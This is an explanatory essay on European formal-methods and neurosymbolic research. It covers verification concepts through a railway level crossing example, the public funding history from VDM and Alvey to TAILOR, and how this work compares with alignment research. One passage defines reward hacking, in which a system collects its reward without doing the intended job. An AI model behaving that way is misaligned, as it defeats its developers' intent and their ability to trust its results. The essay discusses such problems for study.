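# European formal-methods and neurosymbolic research and its place in AI safety

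## What the research communities do and how they differ

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, building and verifying software and hardware. European universities and institutes have worked on them for more than four decades, much of that time with public money, and many of the same institutions study how to combine logic and probability with machine learning. This work has led to an approach to AI safety whose supporters want engineers to state exactly what an AI system must never do, describe its surroundings mathematically, and prove that it stays within those limits. The companies that build the most capable AI models, most of them American, rely chiefly on training a model towards the behaviour they want, testing what it does, and trying to understand its internal workings.

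"European" here refers to work done in the European Union, the United Kingdom or Switzerland, regardless of where the researchers were born.

### Four fields

Specialists disagree about what the definition of formal methods covers. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol gave 130 of them much the same definition at the start of *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, and the replies still showed four different readings of the term. Some respondents counted any use of mathematics in computer science, while others counted only full proofs. The organisers prefer an inclusive reading, which covers even the modest checks that a compiler makes on every program, and the term is used in that sense here. A typical question is whether two trains can ever get a green signal for the same stretch of track. Testers can run the signalling software many times and see no conflict, but only a formal proof answers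 the question for every sequence of events that the mathematical description allows.

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit logic, rules or programs. Its researchers ask, for instance, how likely a rule is to hold in a photographed scene when the only evidence is a neural network's output. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) gives a light-hearted example in which a network uses a camera image of a mathematics department to estimate the probabilities that somebody is happy, has coffee, and has a publication. The rule is that a happy person must have coffee or a publication. Suppose the estimates are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the three facts are independent. The rule is broken only if the person is happy and has neither coffee nor a publication, which has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the rule holds with probability 0.64.

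De Smet and De Raedt turn this sum into a definition of the field's central calculation. Go through every possible assignment of truth values ω, multiply a logic function *l*, which is zero wherever the rule φ fails, by a belief function *b*, which usually comes from the network, and add up the products:

F(φ) = Σ *l*(φ, ω) · *b*(φ, ω)

For continuous quantities, the sum becomes an integral. Developers can also train the network on the result to make the rule more probable.

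A probabilistic program defines a probability distribution that its user can condition on observations. Suppose trains occupy a stretch of track 1% of the time, and a detector picks up 99% of them but also gives a false report 2% of the time when the track is empty. If the detector reports a train, the probability that one is there is one in three. The programmer writes those assumptions as code, and a general inference routine does the arithmetic, even with far more unknowns than anyone could handle by hand. Probabilistic programming shares staff as well as mathematics with verification. In *Model Checking*, the slides for a lecture course at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, Katoen (2019) lists a course on probabilistic programming that he also teaches.

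Alignment researchers try to make capable AI models pursue what their developers or users intend, mostly by training, testing and interpreting the models. They ask, for example, whether a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison will also refuse when the request comes inside a short story.

### A level crossing with six states

Verification researchers like to explain their vocabulary with small examples, and they have used the railway crossing since the 1980s. Level crossings are also a real hazard, and *Towards the Coordination and Verification of Heterogeneous Systems with Data and Time* (2025) reports over 400 accidents a year at them in the European Union. Trains take so long to brake that they normally do not stop for crossings, so road users have to be off the track before a train arrives.

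Take a train that is far, near or crossing, and a gate that is open or closed. That makes six states, and one of them, with the train crossing and the gate open, is forbidden. Three rules govern the changes:

1. A train goes from far to near, from near to crossing, and from crossing back to far.
2. The gate closes when a train is near, and opens only when the train is far.
3. The gate always finishes closing before a near train reaches the crossing.

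Now start with the train far and the gate open, and follow every move that the rules permit.

| Train | Gate | Reachable? |
|---|---|---|
| far | open | yes, the starting state |
| near | open | yes, when a train approaches |
| near | closed | yes, when the gate then closes |
| crossing | closed | yes, when the train enters |
| far | closed | yes, when the train leaves |
| crossing | open | no |

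From "far, closed" the gate may open, which leads back to the start, or another train may approach, which leads to "near, closed". Both states are already in the table, so the search is over. Only two moves could produce the forbidden state. A train could enter while the gate is open, which rule 3 excludes, or the gate could open while a train is crossing, which rule 2 excludes.

The requirement that the train is never crossing while the gate is open is the *specification*, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The three rules are the *model*, and also a small *world model*, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which a system acts and the effects of its actions. *Verification* means showing by proof or exhaustive check that a model or program meets its specification in every case covered, as the search did here. The list of five reachable states can then serve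 as a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose validity implies a property. Finding the list is easy with five states but hard with billions. A sceptic can check it without repeating the search, by confirming that the starting state is on the list, that no permitted move leads off it, and that the forbidden state is not on it. In *certification*, by contrast, an authority or assessor officially approves a product against a published safety standard. A proof may be part of the evidence.

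Safety now depends on rule 3, which is a claim about motors and distances. *Timed Automata Benchmark Description* (Fontana and Cleaveland, 2020) uses clocks instead. A train signals its approach 4 time units before it enters the crossing, the controller takes up to 1 unit to react, and the gate takes 2 units to come down. Since 1 + 2 is less than 4, the gate is down in time and the safety property holds. But if frost slows the gate that the railway actually installed, so that it takes 4 units to come down, it may not be down until 5 units after the signal. The train arrives after 4 units, so it may be on the crossing for up to 1 unit while the gate is still moving.

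The proof is correct, but the figure 2 in the model is wrong. As long as the model contains that figure, a checking program will report that the property holds, and its report gives no assurance to a driver waiting at the real crossing. With the right figure, the same program would find the fault and print the path to it: far and open, near and open, crossing and open.

Specialists get even small models wrong. In *What Petri Nets Oblige Us to Say*, Elyasaf, Yaacov and Weiss (2022) examined three published models of the crossing, the original by Leveson and Stolzy from 1987 and two by Ghazel and Liu from 2016. All three are Petri nets, a graphical notation for systems in which several things happen at once. They judged all three incorrect, with some legitimate sequences of events missing and some unintended ones possible, and blamed the extra interlocks that the modellers had needed to join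 the train part to the gate part. Their verdict calls for some caution, because they were promoting a rival notation and had to extract the requirements themselves, as the 1987 paper did not list any. Still, the crossing is a textbook example with a handful of states, and the models had been in print for years.

The specification can also be wrong. A gate that never opens satisfies the safety rule, so the problem statement that Fontana and Cleaveland quote also requires the gate to be up as often as possible. Other requirements may still be missing. Sifakis, an inventor of model checking who shared the 2007 Turing Award with Clarke and Emerson, writes in their joint essay *Model Checking* that software can test whether a set of requirements contradicts itself, but researchers have not agreed on what would make the set complete. Neurosymbolic systems have a version of this problem called the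 reasoning shortcut, where a system gives right answers while its internal concepts mean the wrong things.

A checking program is *sound* if everything it reports as verified holds in the model checked, and *complete* if it can verify everything that holds there. A tool that ignored time would have to allow for a train entering before the gate is down, so it would raise a false alarm even for the fast gate. Such a tool is sound but incomplete. A tool that checked only the first move would be unsound, because it would report the frozen gate as verified even though the forbidden state comes on the second move.

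Exhaustive search through six states is sound and complete. For programs in general, no automatic tool can be sound, complete and certain to finish, because the questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers all of them. Tool builders must therefore accept that a tool may run forever, miss errors or raise false alarms, as Cousot (2008) explains in *Abstract Interpretation*. He also writes that model checking may be "sound on the model but unsound on the system", which applies to the frost example.

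### Three ways of verifying

*Model checking* is the search just described, done by a program on a finite model. If the property fails, the program outputs a counterexample. The method's weakness is the number of states, which triples with each added track. A crossing with ten tracks has 118,098 states, and real designs have so many that engineers must compress or simplify the model before searching it.

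*Abstract interpretation* replaces the exact values in a program with a coarser description that is certain to include them all, such as "the speed lies between 0 and 160". If no value in that description leads to an error, the program is safe. If one does, the error may be real, or it may appear only because the description includes values the program never takes.

A *proof assistant* is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs that a small trusted core checks. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that users need not trust the large amount of surrounding software that helps find proofs, because the core rejects any invalid proof that software produces. Proof assistants require more of their users than model checking does, but they can prove statements that no finite search can cover, such as that the crossing is safe with any number of tracks.

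### How alignment researchers work

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety research back to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines more intelligent than people. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this worry into engineering problems, including reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing the intended job, and scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge.

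Mainstream alignment research is mostly experimental. The term here covers only three activities, as practised at the large AI companies and at the institutes, testing organisations and university groups that study the same models. The first is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, developers turn the comparisons into a reward signal, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer people preferred. The second is behavioural evaluation, which means putting the finished model into many situations and recording what it does. It includes red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The third is interpretability, in which researchers examine the numbers inside the network to find out what it represents and how it arrives at an output.

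To a verification researcher, evaluating an AI system's behaviour is like checking a railway crossing by watching trains pass. Cousot gives the general objection in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*: testing considers only some of the possible executions, so it can miss the bad ones. Training on feedback draws a similar objection. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) distinguish encouraging a system to comply from enforcing compliance. Rewards and penalties encourage compliance, but the system can trade them off against other things. Their example of enforcement is the *shield*, a component that blocks or replaces a learned controller's actions when a model shows them to be unsafe. At the crossing, a controller trained to keep road queues short could issue any command, but the shield would block commands to open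 the gate while a train was near. Guaranteed safe AI extends this idea to AI in general by letting a system act only where a proof shows that it meets a safety specification relative to a world model.

The shield, though, needs a correct sensor reading and a correct closing time, and Marra and colleagues say that its guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. Alignment researchers can also make the more basic objection that nobody has a specification of an honest answer, or a world model that includes everyone who talks to a chatbot and what they do afterwards, so there is no table of states to fill in. Training and testing can at least begin without such a table, and they are most of the available safety methods for the systems the public now uses.

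### Where the work happens

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and much of the independent research on alignment is done across the bay in Berkeley. The other large centre is London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, as does the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. Public programmes in the European Union tend to use the term "trustworthy AI", which means AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and so covers much more than proofs or alignment.

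This geographic divide is only a tendency. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson founded model checking in the United States in 1981, and Sifakis did so independently in France. SPIN, one of the best-known model checkers, comes from Bell Labs in New Jersey. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the small trusted core of the proof assistant originated at Stanford, and researchers in Edinburgh then developed it further. The proof assistants Isabelle, from Cambridge and Munich, and Rocq, from France, are European. But Lean, which most current work with AI-written proofs relies on, began at Microsoft Research in 2013. Australian researchers produced the machine-checked proof of seL4, the core of an operating system. The level crossing example is American, and the US National Science Foundation funded Fontana and Cleaveland's version of it. Europe also has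 alignment groups, including Google DeepMind.

So a map of the communities will not settle much. It leaves open how separate they are, judging by who writes papers together, who reads whom and who funds them. It also leaves open what mistakes or wasted effort the separation has caused that people on the other side already knew how to avoid.

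## Programme records: how public money built European verification research

The public programmes that paid for much of Europe's early verification research began as industrial policy. Ministers in London and officials in Brussels wanted to protect their computer manufacturers from Japanese competition. Academics who had spent the 1970s working out how to reason about computer programs could now get funding for that work. Two of their methods had been developed partly inside an American company.

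### VDM and Z

In 1973 a team at IBM's laboratory in Vienna set out to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, for the language PL/I, starting with a mathematical description of the language. IBM headquarters cut back the project in February 1974. Bjørner (2024) recalls in *Formal Methods* that the team finished its description and then broke up. Peter Lucas went to the United States, Cliff Jones to Britain by way of Brussels, and Dines Bjørner to Denmark. They took the Vienna Development Method (VDM) with them.

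A VDM specification states what must be true before an operation starts and what must be true when it ends. For a whole-number square root, the input x must not be negative, and the result r must satisfy

r² ≤ x < (r + 1)²

For x = 10 the only answer is 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The formula doesn't specify how to find r, so the programmer may choose any method but has to show that its result always satisfies the formula.

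The other notation, Z, took shape at Oxford from about 1979, when the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial shared an office there with Jones. In Z, engineers describe a system in set theory and divide the description into small units called schemas, many of which relate the state before an operation to the state after it. From the end of 1981, IBM's British laboratory at Hursley had a contract with Oxford to try Z on CICS, the transaction software of many banks and retailers. Jones and Thomas (2022), in *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK*, reproduce a chart that they regard as strong evidence that the engineers using Z caught more of their mistakes early, although IBM left the numbers off the vertical axis. The IBM and Oxford teams won a Queen's Award in 1992. When four of the participants met in 2011, they found hardly any trace of Z at Hursley. Its supporters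 had moved to other jobs, and less sympathetic managers had taken over the choice of methods.

Jones helped create VDM, and Martyn Thomas co-founded Praxis, a company that built software with both VDM and Z. Given those ties, it counts in their favour that they also tell how the story ended. Abrial had moved on to the B method, which French railway engineers adopted.

### Alvey

Britain's Alvey programme was named after John Alvey, a British Telecom executive who led the committee that proposed it. The government announced it on 28 April 1983 (Hansard, 1983). Universities would do about £50 million of research over five years and industry about £300 million. The state would pay all the academic costs and half the industrial ones, about £200 million in total, from the budgets of the industry, education and defence departments. The committee had wanted the state to pay 90% for some industrial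 projects, but ministers feared that companies paying so little would not bother to use the results. Members of the House of Lords complained that the sum was too small and asked what the Japanese were spending, but nobody mentioned safety.

Software engineering was one of the Alvey programme's four areas. Another was "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name leading academics came up with to avoid the term "artificial intelligence", which a damning review had discredited in 1973 (Georghiou, 2018, *To every thing there is a season*). Alvey therefore supported both formal methods and AI, but in separate divisions. Rob Witty, deputy head of the software division, had earlier coordinated a Science Research Council programme on distributed computing. Much of that programme was about how to specify and verify parallel systems, and he brought that interest to Alvey.

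By October 1985 the government expected to put £40 million into about 85 software projects, according to Hansard (1985). In the largest, the £5.5 million IPSE 2.5, Manchester University worked with the computer maker ICL and other firms to build a set of development tools. One product was a proof assistant called Mural, which the atomic energy establishment at Winfrith licensed. The Alvey programme as a whole included 210 projects and involved 2,500 people at its peak.

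Brian Oakley, who directed the Alvey programme, thought the software division's main achievement was to get formal methods out of the universities and into industry. He compared the likely economic effects to those of the nineteenth-century revolution in civil engineering. Georghiou, who spent seven years evaluating Alvey with colleagues from Manchester and Sussex, is much less enthusiastic. They found that the programme had largely met its technical aims and enlarged the research community, but few firms were willing or able to use the results, and leading participants such as GEC and Plessey were losing ground.

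Keith Lines's experience fits the second verdict better. He specified an examination-results system in Z for his degree and then worked on an Alvey project at Kent. In *FACS FACTS Issue 2026-1* (2026), the newsletter of the British formal methods group BCS-FACS, he remembers the bemused looks his Z project got at job interviews and an especially unpleasant encounter with Plessey. One graduate's interviews are weak evidence, but the evaluators studied the whole programme while it was running and had no method to promote, so their judgement deserves more weight than the director's.

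### ESPRIT

The European Community's counterpart was ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology. Research ministers approved it on 28 February 1984 at a cost over five years of 1,500 million ECU, the accounting unit that preceded the euro. The Community would pay half (Hansard, 1984).

ESPRIT's rules reflected its commercial aims. Each project needed at least two independent industrial partners from different member states, so a group of universities could not have qualified on its own, according to *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988*, an entry in the European Commission's CORDIS research database. ESPRIT and Alvey probably developed in parallel. Georghiou describes Alvey as the template for ESPRIT's projects, but British companies were already taking part in ESPRIT when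 ministers announced Alvey.

The second phase of Esprit followed a year in which the British government opposed the proposed Community funding. The Scientist reported in *Esprit Funds 2nd Phase of Work* that it was worth about $4 billion, including the companies' share, and secured the work of 3,000 researchers. The second phase also introduced Basic Research Actions, which supported scientific cooperation across Europe and could fund consortia made up entirely of universities. A bulletin for theoretical computer scientists announced the plans of twelve of these actions in 1989 and 1990. One was CONCUR, on the theory of systems whose parts run at the same time, and its conference still meets every year.

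Basic research remained the smaller part of ESPRIT. The third phase had about 1,338 million ECU for 1991 to 1994, according to CORDIS's *RTD programme in the field of information technologies*. According to CORDIS's *ESPRIT III first results of call for proposals*, its first call produced 212 industrial projects and 99 basic research projects and working groups. Later European programmes continued to fund multinational consortia, including the AI network TAILOR.

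### ProCoS

ProCoS (Provably Correct Systems), one of the Basic Research Actions, grew out of an idea from Computational Logic Inc. in Austin, Texas, where J Moore and his colleagues had built what they called a stack. Its top layer was Micro-Gypsy, a small programming language similar to Pascal, followed by an assembly language, machine code, and a processor described gate by gate. They had proved that each translation down the stack preserved the program's meaning, so a program proved correct at the top would also behave correctly on the processor.

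A theorem prover had checked all these proofs, but nobody had proved the prover correct. *Experiences from the European ProCoS Projects* (Bowen, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) explains that its users relied on extensive testing, and that the theories built into it had been tested much less. Bjørner and Tony Hoare of Oxford, who had been a guest researcher in Austin, wanted to extend the stack into a "tower" with firmer foundations. They would state and prove every correctness property mathematically, from the customer's requirements down to the hardware.

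Hoare sketched the problem in Bjørner's notebook during a coffee break in November 1987. He took as given the meaning *spec*(D) of every program D in Occam, a language for parallel computing, and the behaviour *behav*(M) of every chip design M. The task was to find one chip M and one compiler, *code*, such that for every program D

*behav*(M) / *code*(D) ≤ *spec*(D)

The left side is what the chip does after loading the compiled program. The sign ≤ means the chip does only what the program's meaning allows.

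| Phase | Dates | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| ProCoS | May 1989 to February 1992 | Technical University of Denmark (coordinator), Kiel, Oxford, Royal Holloway, Aarhus, Manchester |
| ProCoS II | 1992 to 1995 | Oxford (coordinator), Oldenburg, Kiel, Technical University of Denmark |
| Working Group | 1994 to 1997 | 25 partners from universities and industry |

Oldenburg was in fact there from the start, because the Kiel professor Hans Langmaack gave it one of his research posts.

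The Kiel group soon found that a correct compiler takes more than a correct code generator. A compiler first analyses the source text and often rearranges the program to make it faster, and either step can change what the program means. Another compiler must also translate the compiler itself, and a fault there can introduce errors even if the proof is perfect. The group worked on each of these problems, and reports that it secured the whole path from an extended Occam to the machine code of the Transputer, a British processor. Unlike the Texans, ProCoS did not insist on machine-checked proofs, so to some extent it relied on the care of its own mathematicians instead of on an unproved prover. Verisoft, a later German project which the Texas stack also inspired, did insist on machine checking, and used the proof assistant Isabelle.

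Bowen and colleagues name two bodies of theory as the most enduring results. The project proposal had not foreseen the first of them, Duration Calculus, a logic for requirements about how long something lasts. Its standard example is a gas burner, which lets out a little unburnt gas whenever it ignites. Short leaks are harmless, but too much leaking within a short time could cause an explosion. Let ℓ be the length in seconds of any period of observation, and ∫Leak the total time within it during which gas leaks. The requirement is

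ℓ ≥ 60 ⇒ 20 · ∫Leak ≤ ℓ

In any period of a minute or more, gas may leak for at most a twentieth of the time. A controller can meet this requirement by stopping every leak within 1 second and keeping leaks at least 30 seconds apart. Suppose a period of ℓ seconds contains n leaks lasting L seconds in total. Since no leak exceeds a second, L ≤ n. The n − 1 gaps between leaks last at least 30 seconds each, so ℓ ≥ L + 30(n − 1) ≥ 31L − 30. Hence L ≤ (ℓ + 30)/31, which is less than ℓ/20 whenever ℓ is at least 55.

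Zhou Chaochen developed the calculus with Hoare and the Danish researcher Anders Ravn. Zhou came from Beijing to Denmark in 1989 for six months and stayed four years. Hoare and He Jifeng presented the second lasting result, Unifying Theories of Programming, in a 1998 book. They treat both specifications and programs as logical formulas about what an observer can see, so a program is correct if its formula implies the specification's. The theory has had its own symposium since 2006.

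The Danish group did not last. Bjørner writes that his old institute no longer has an identifiable core of colleagues who work as they did in the 1990s, and he thinks his departure to run a United Nations institute in Macau may have ended that way of working. Oldenburg, by contrast, had large grants from the German Research Foundation for related work until 2021.

### The small trusted core

Hoare and Bjørner saw that the prover in the Texas stack was too complicated to take on trust, a problem that already had another remedy. The British computer scientist Robin Milner had written a proof checker called LCF, for Logic for Computable Functions, at Stanford in 1972. It kept every step of a proof in memory and tended to run out of space. At Edinburgh, Milner and his colleagues built a new version that kept only the theorems and discarded their proofs, so they needed a different way to ensure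 that the theorems could be trusted.

They found it in the design of a new programming language, ML, which has a data type called *theorem*. Only a few functions can create a value of this type, and each applies one rule of logic. One of them, for example, takes the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and returns the theorem "B". These functions are the trusted core. Because ML rejects any program that creates a theorem any other way, users need not trust the code that searches for proofs. The core still runs on a compiler and a chip, so the difficulty the Kiel group met remains, but there is far less to check.

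LCF became the model for many later proof assistants, as Jones and Thomas note. Mike Gordon, who had worked on LCF in Edinburgh, adapted it at Cambridge in the 1980s to verify hardware, and called the result HOL. Lawrence Paulson, also at Cambridge, began Isabelle in 1986 so that one core could serve many logics, and Tobias Nipkow's group in Munich later developed it with him. Coq, which its developers renamed Rocq in 2025, grew out of work that Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet began in France in 1984. It is less directly derived from LCF, as it stores each proof and has a small kernel recheck it, an idea that goes back to the Dutch Automath project of the 1960s. But its developers wrote it in a French dialect of ML, and an ESPRIT Basic Research Action called Logical Frameworks brought them together with Isabelle's developers around 1990.

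Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft's laboratory in Redmond, Washington. Lean's logic is closely related to Coq's, and like Coq, Lean relies on a small kernel.

Users can still state the wrong theorem, and Jones and Thomas say there are numerous stories of machine-checked proofs that did not prove what the user meant to prove.

### Who paid in the United States

In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), the Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes the US National Security Agency and other parts of the defence establishment as major funders of verification from the 1970s. They wanted computers that could hold secrets at several classification levels without letting users read anything above their clearance. Testing offers poor protection here, because a spy will look for gaps the testers missed. In 1983 the Department of Defense published the "Orange Book", a standard for secure computers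 whose top class required formal specification and verification of the design. The Texas stack grew out of this work, since Micro-Gypsy is a cut-down version of Gypsy, a language for writing verified software.

A British minister, by contrast, told Parliament in 1985 that no Alvey software project was specifically related to defence. The defence ministry's only involvement in the projects until then was unfunded supervision of one £10,000 academic study.

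The contrast is still a matter of degree. The same ministry helped pay for Alvey as a whole, and its research establishment at Malvern developed program-analysis tools and a processor called VIPER. Avra Cohn verified part of VIPER's design in HOL at Cambridge. According to MacKenzie, a company that had invested in VIPER sued the ministry for overstating what the proofs covered, but went into liquidation before a court could rule. From 1991 an interim British defence standard required formal specification and verification of safety-critical software. American security money also reached Britain. The National Security Agency paid Praxis to build Tokeneer, an experimental system for controlling access to a secure area. The agency could find no faults in the software, but it gave Praxis no further projects.

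The difference in funders probably affected which problems researchers chose more than it affected the mathematics they used. An American agency could ask for a specific property, that secrets must not leak. The European programmes asked for collaboration and competitiveness, which left academics free to work on problems such as gas burners.

### Participants and a historian

Most of this history comes from people who took part in it. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing who learned VDM as a student at Manchester, regards such accounts as a vital starting point, but warns in *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods* that memory is unreliable about dates, figures and causes. The ProCoS recollections, for example, differ on how Duration Calculus began. Bjørner remembers that it began after a talk on voltage spikes in switching circuits, when Zhou, Hoare and Ravn spent an hour at a whiteboard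 in the next room. Michael Hansen, who sat next to Zhou at the same meeting, remembers the same speaker presenting the requirements for gas burners, and Zhou whispering the key ideas to him.

Haigh also doubts that the field has changed ordinary programming much. Manchester put VDM into its introductory course in 1986, but the textbook never had a second edition, and he is fairly confident that no revolution in programming followed. While revising a general history of computing, he could not find a way to fit program verification and formal specification into the story. He admits that he has never studied the history of formal methods and doesn't have much sense of how widely engineers use them today, though he knows that automated model checkers are widely used. His doubts are evidence of how little of the field was visible from outside, which participants are badly placed to judge.

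Programme records show who received money, how much, and for what stated purpose, but not whether the results would have come anyway, because there was no comparable group of unfunded researchers. Jonathan Bowen, who worked with ProCoS at Oxford and is well placed to judge, is certain that decades of international collaboration would not have happened in the same way without it. Duration Calculus is harder to credit to the funding, since Zhou had been visiting Denmark since 1982, before ESPRIT existed. VDM and LCF are both older than the programmes.

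The best sign that public money mattered is that it helped researchers continue their work after IBM lost interest. IBM gave up its Vienna project in 1974, and its Hursley laboratory later moved away from Z. The people who had developed the methods carried on in universities and a few small firms. The European Community co-sponsored a Danish compiler for the language Ada, which Bjørner's colleagues built on the Vienna ideas. It also paid for several years of meetings of VDM experts in Brussels, which grew into the Formal Methods Europe conferences.

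## Programme records: from logic programming to "trustworthy AI"

Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state plan for a new kind of computer, worried the ministers behind Alvey and ESPRIT. According to *A Tribute to Alain Colmerauer*, the project adopted Prolog as its main language. Colmerauer's group had created Prolog in Marseille, so the Japanese project relied on a European invention. A Prolog programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them, an approach called logic programming. A second line of European research grew out of logic programming, led by researchers who wanted to combine logic with machine learning.

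### Edinburgh and Marseille

Colmerauer wanted people to be able to converse with a computer in French. His earlier software, Q-systems, was used for many years to translate Canadian weather reports from English. It could analyse sentences, but he wanted to write a complete question-answering system in logic. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) lists this aim among the origins of Prolog. He still needed an efficient way for a computer to draw conclusions. Robert Kowalski in Edinburgh, working with Donald Kuehner, had found a way to reduce the search a theorem prover has to make, and Colmerauer raised the money to bring Kowalski to Marseille in 1971. The Marseille group had a contract with IRIA, the French state computing institute, and finished the first version of Prolog in 1972.

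Körner and colleagues use a tiny program to test whether a system counts as Prolog. It contains two statements about joining lists:

1. Joining the empty list to X gives X.
2. If joining X to Y gives Z, then joining "H followed by X" to Y gives "H followed by Z".

When asked to join [1, 2] to [3], Prolog returns [1, 2, 3]. When asked which two lists join to make [1, 2], it returns all three answers: the empty list and [1, 2], [1] and [2], and [1, 2] and the empty list. It needs no separate instructions for splitting a list, because the two statements describe what joining means and Prolog can use them in either direction. But ordinary Prolog tries rules in a fixed order, and it can follow an endless chain of them without reaching an answer that follows logically.

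Kowalski later moved to Imperial College London, where he coordinated Compulog, an ESPRIT Basic Research Action on logic programming that began in 1989, the same year as ProCoS.

### Learning rules from examples

Prolog's users had to write the rules themselves. In 1991 Stephen Muggleton, an Edinburgh graduate at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, gave the name *inductive logic programming* to the attempt to have a computer find them. The user supplies background knowledge B, some true examples E⁺ and some false ones E⁻. The computer looks for a set of rules H such that

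B ∧ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and B ∧ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

where ⊨ means "logically implies". Suppose B states that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carla's. The true example is that Ann is Carla's grandparent, and the false one is that Ann is Bob's grandparent. The rule "everyone is everyone's grandparent" implies both, so it fails. The rule "X is Z's grandparent if X is the parent of someone who is Z's parent" implies only the true one. A person can read that rule and dispute it, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. But in this strict form a single mislabelled example is enough to exclude the right rule.

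ESPRIT funded two projects on inductive logic programming, ILP from 1992 and ILP2 from 1996. The Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium, where Luc De Raedt became known in the field, took part in both. As a professor in Freiburg, he then worked on APrIL and its successor APrIL II, European projects that added probability to the method so that it could handle noisy data. In 2007, as he was returning to Leuven, he and colleagues published ProbLog, an extension of Prolog in which facts have probabilities. DeepProbLog, in which a neural network can supply those probabilities, followed in 2018. The European Research Council has since given De Raedt two Advanced Grants, its award for established researchers, for SYNTH, on automating data science, and DeepLog, on neurosymbolic AI. European programmes have thus funded his work on logic and learning for more than thirty years, including several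 periods when most other AI researchers had little interest in it.

Artur d'Avila Garcez started from the neural network instead. In the 1990s he and Gerson Zaverucha of Rio de Janeiro devised a method that turns each rule of a logic program into one hidden unit of a network and then trains the network on examples. Garcez, who works at City, University of London, also helped start the workshop series on neural-symbolic learning, which first met in Edinburgh in 2005. In 2016 he and Luciano Serafini published Logic Tensor Networks, which lets a statement be true to any degree between 0 and 1, so training can gradually raise a rule's degree of truth. Serafini works at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research foundation supported by the province of Trento.

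### Probabilistic programming in Cambridge and Oxford

No single programme developed probabilistic programming. In Cambridge it began in medical statistics, when a unit of Britain's state-funded Medical Research Council started work in 1989 on BUGS, which let statisticians write probabilistic programs. Microsoft funded and developed Infer.NET at its Cambridge laboratory. Later, Zoubin Ghahramani's group at the University of Cambridge produced Turing, another probabilistic programming system.

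Frank Wood's group at Oxford built the language Anglican with money from DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, which ran a programme on probabilistic programming from 2013. Sam Staton, also at Oxford, has a European Research Council grant, BLAST, for work on what probabilistic programs mean. This is difficult because programs often pass functions to one another as if they were numbers, and Robert Aumann showed in 1961 that standard probability theory cannot handle random functions in full generality. Heunen, Kammar, Staton and Yang offered a way round this in 2017 with a new kind of mathematical space that can handle random functions. As in Vienna in 1973, researchers needed an exact account of the language before they could prove anything about programs written in it.

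### The 2019 guidelines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. The Union's definition of trustworthy AI comes from the group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which appeared in April 2019 and also set out seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
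- transparency, including explainability
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The group also suggested ways to build the requirements into a system. Engineers could write rules that the system must always follow and list behaviours it must never show, and a separate process could monitor compliance. This is close to a shield, but it takes up only a few lines of the guidelines, and one of the seven requirements covers both safety and robustness.

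Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden was a member of the expert group. Within a year of the guidelines, he was also leading a large research network that aimed to develop the scientific basis for them.

### TAILOR

The Commission opened a call for networks of AI research centres, titled "Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres". In March 2020 Linköping University (2020) announced that about €50 million would go to four networks and a fifth project to coordinate them. One of the four was TAILOR ("Foundations of Trustworthy AI: Integrating Reasoning, Learning and Optimization"). Over 130 universities and organisations had applied to join it, and Heintz's team chose 55 partners from 20 countries. They included Leuven, Oxford, Imperial College, the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, and companies such as Bosch and Volkswagen.

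The European Union provided TAILOR's entire €12 million budget, according to the University of Pisa, whose own share was €103,437.50. The budget averaged about €218,000 for each of the 55 partners over the whole project, enough to employ a researcher for a few years but not to build up a laboratory. Work began on 1 September 2020 and was due to end three years later, but the University of Oxford's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI* gives the end date as 31 August 2024.

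According to the project's official objective, in CORDIS's *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable*, "the only way" to achieve trustworthiness is to integrate learning, optimisation and reasoning, because none of them will be sufficient alone. Optimisation here means finding the best solution that satisfies a set of constraints, such as a timetable with no clashes. The objective includes no evidence for this strong claim, which was the premise of the funding application and suited a consortium whose members already worked in all three fields.

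ZHAW's *TAILOR*, a project page from a Swiss university, describes those fields as "mostly-disjoint communities" that TAILOR would bring together. After 18 months the partners had published over 100 scientific articles, of which CORDIS reports that "more than 14" involved two or more partners. The pandemic had prevented in-person project meetings throughout that time, so the partners may have collaborated more later. A joint article doesn't necessarily combine two fields, since partners from different countries often have the same speciality.

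### The roadmap

TAILOR's main plan for future research, the *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, covers 2022 to 2030. It is based on material collected in workshops, because an earlier questionnaire to work package leaders got too few answers to build a roadmap from.

The first half follows the vocabulary of the guidelines, with chapters on explainability, safety and robustness, fairness, accountability, privacy, and sustainability. Of the guidelines' seven requirements, only human agency and oversight, the one closest to the concerns of alignment researchers, has no chapter of its own.

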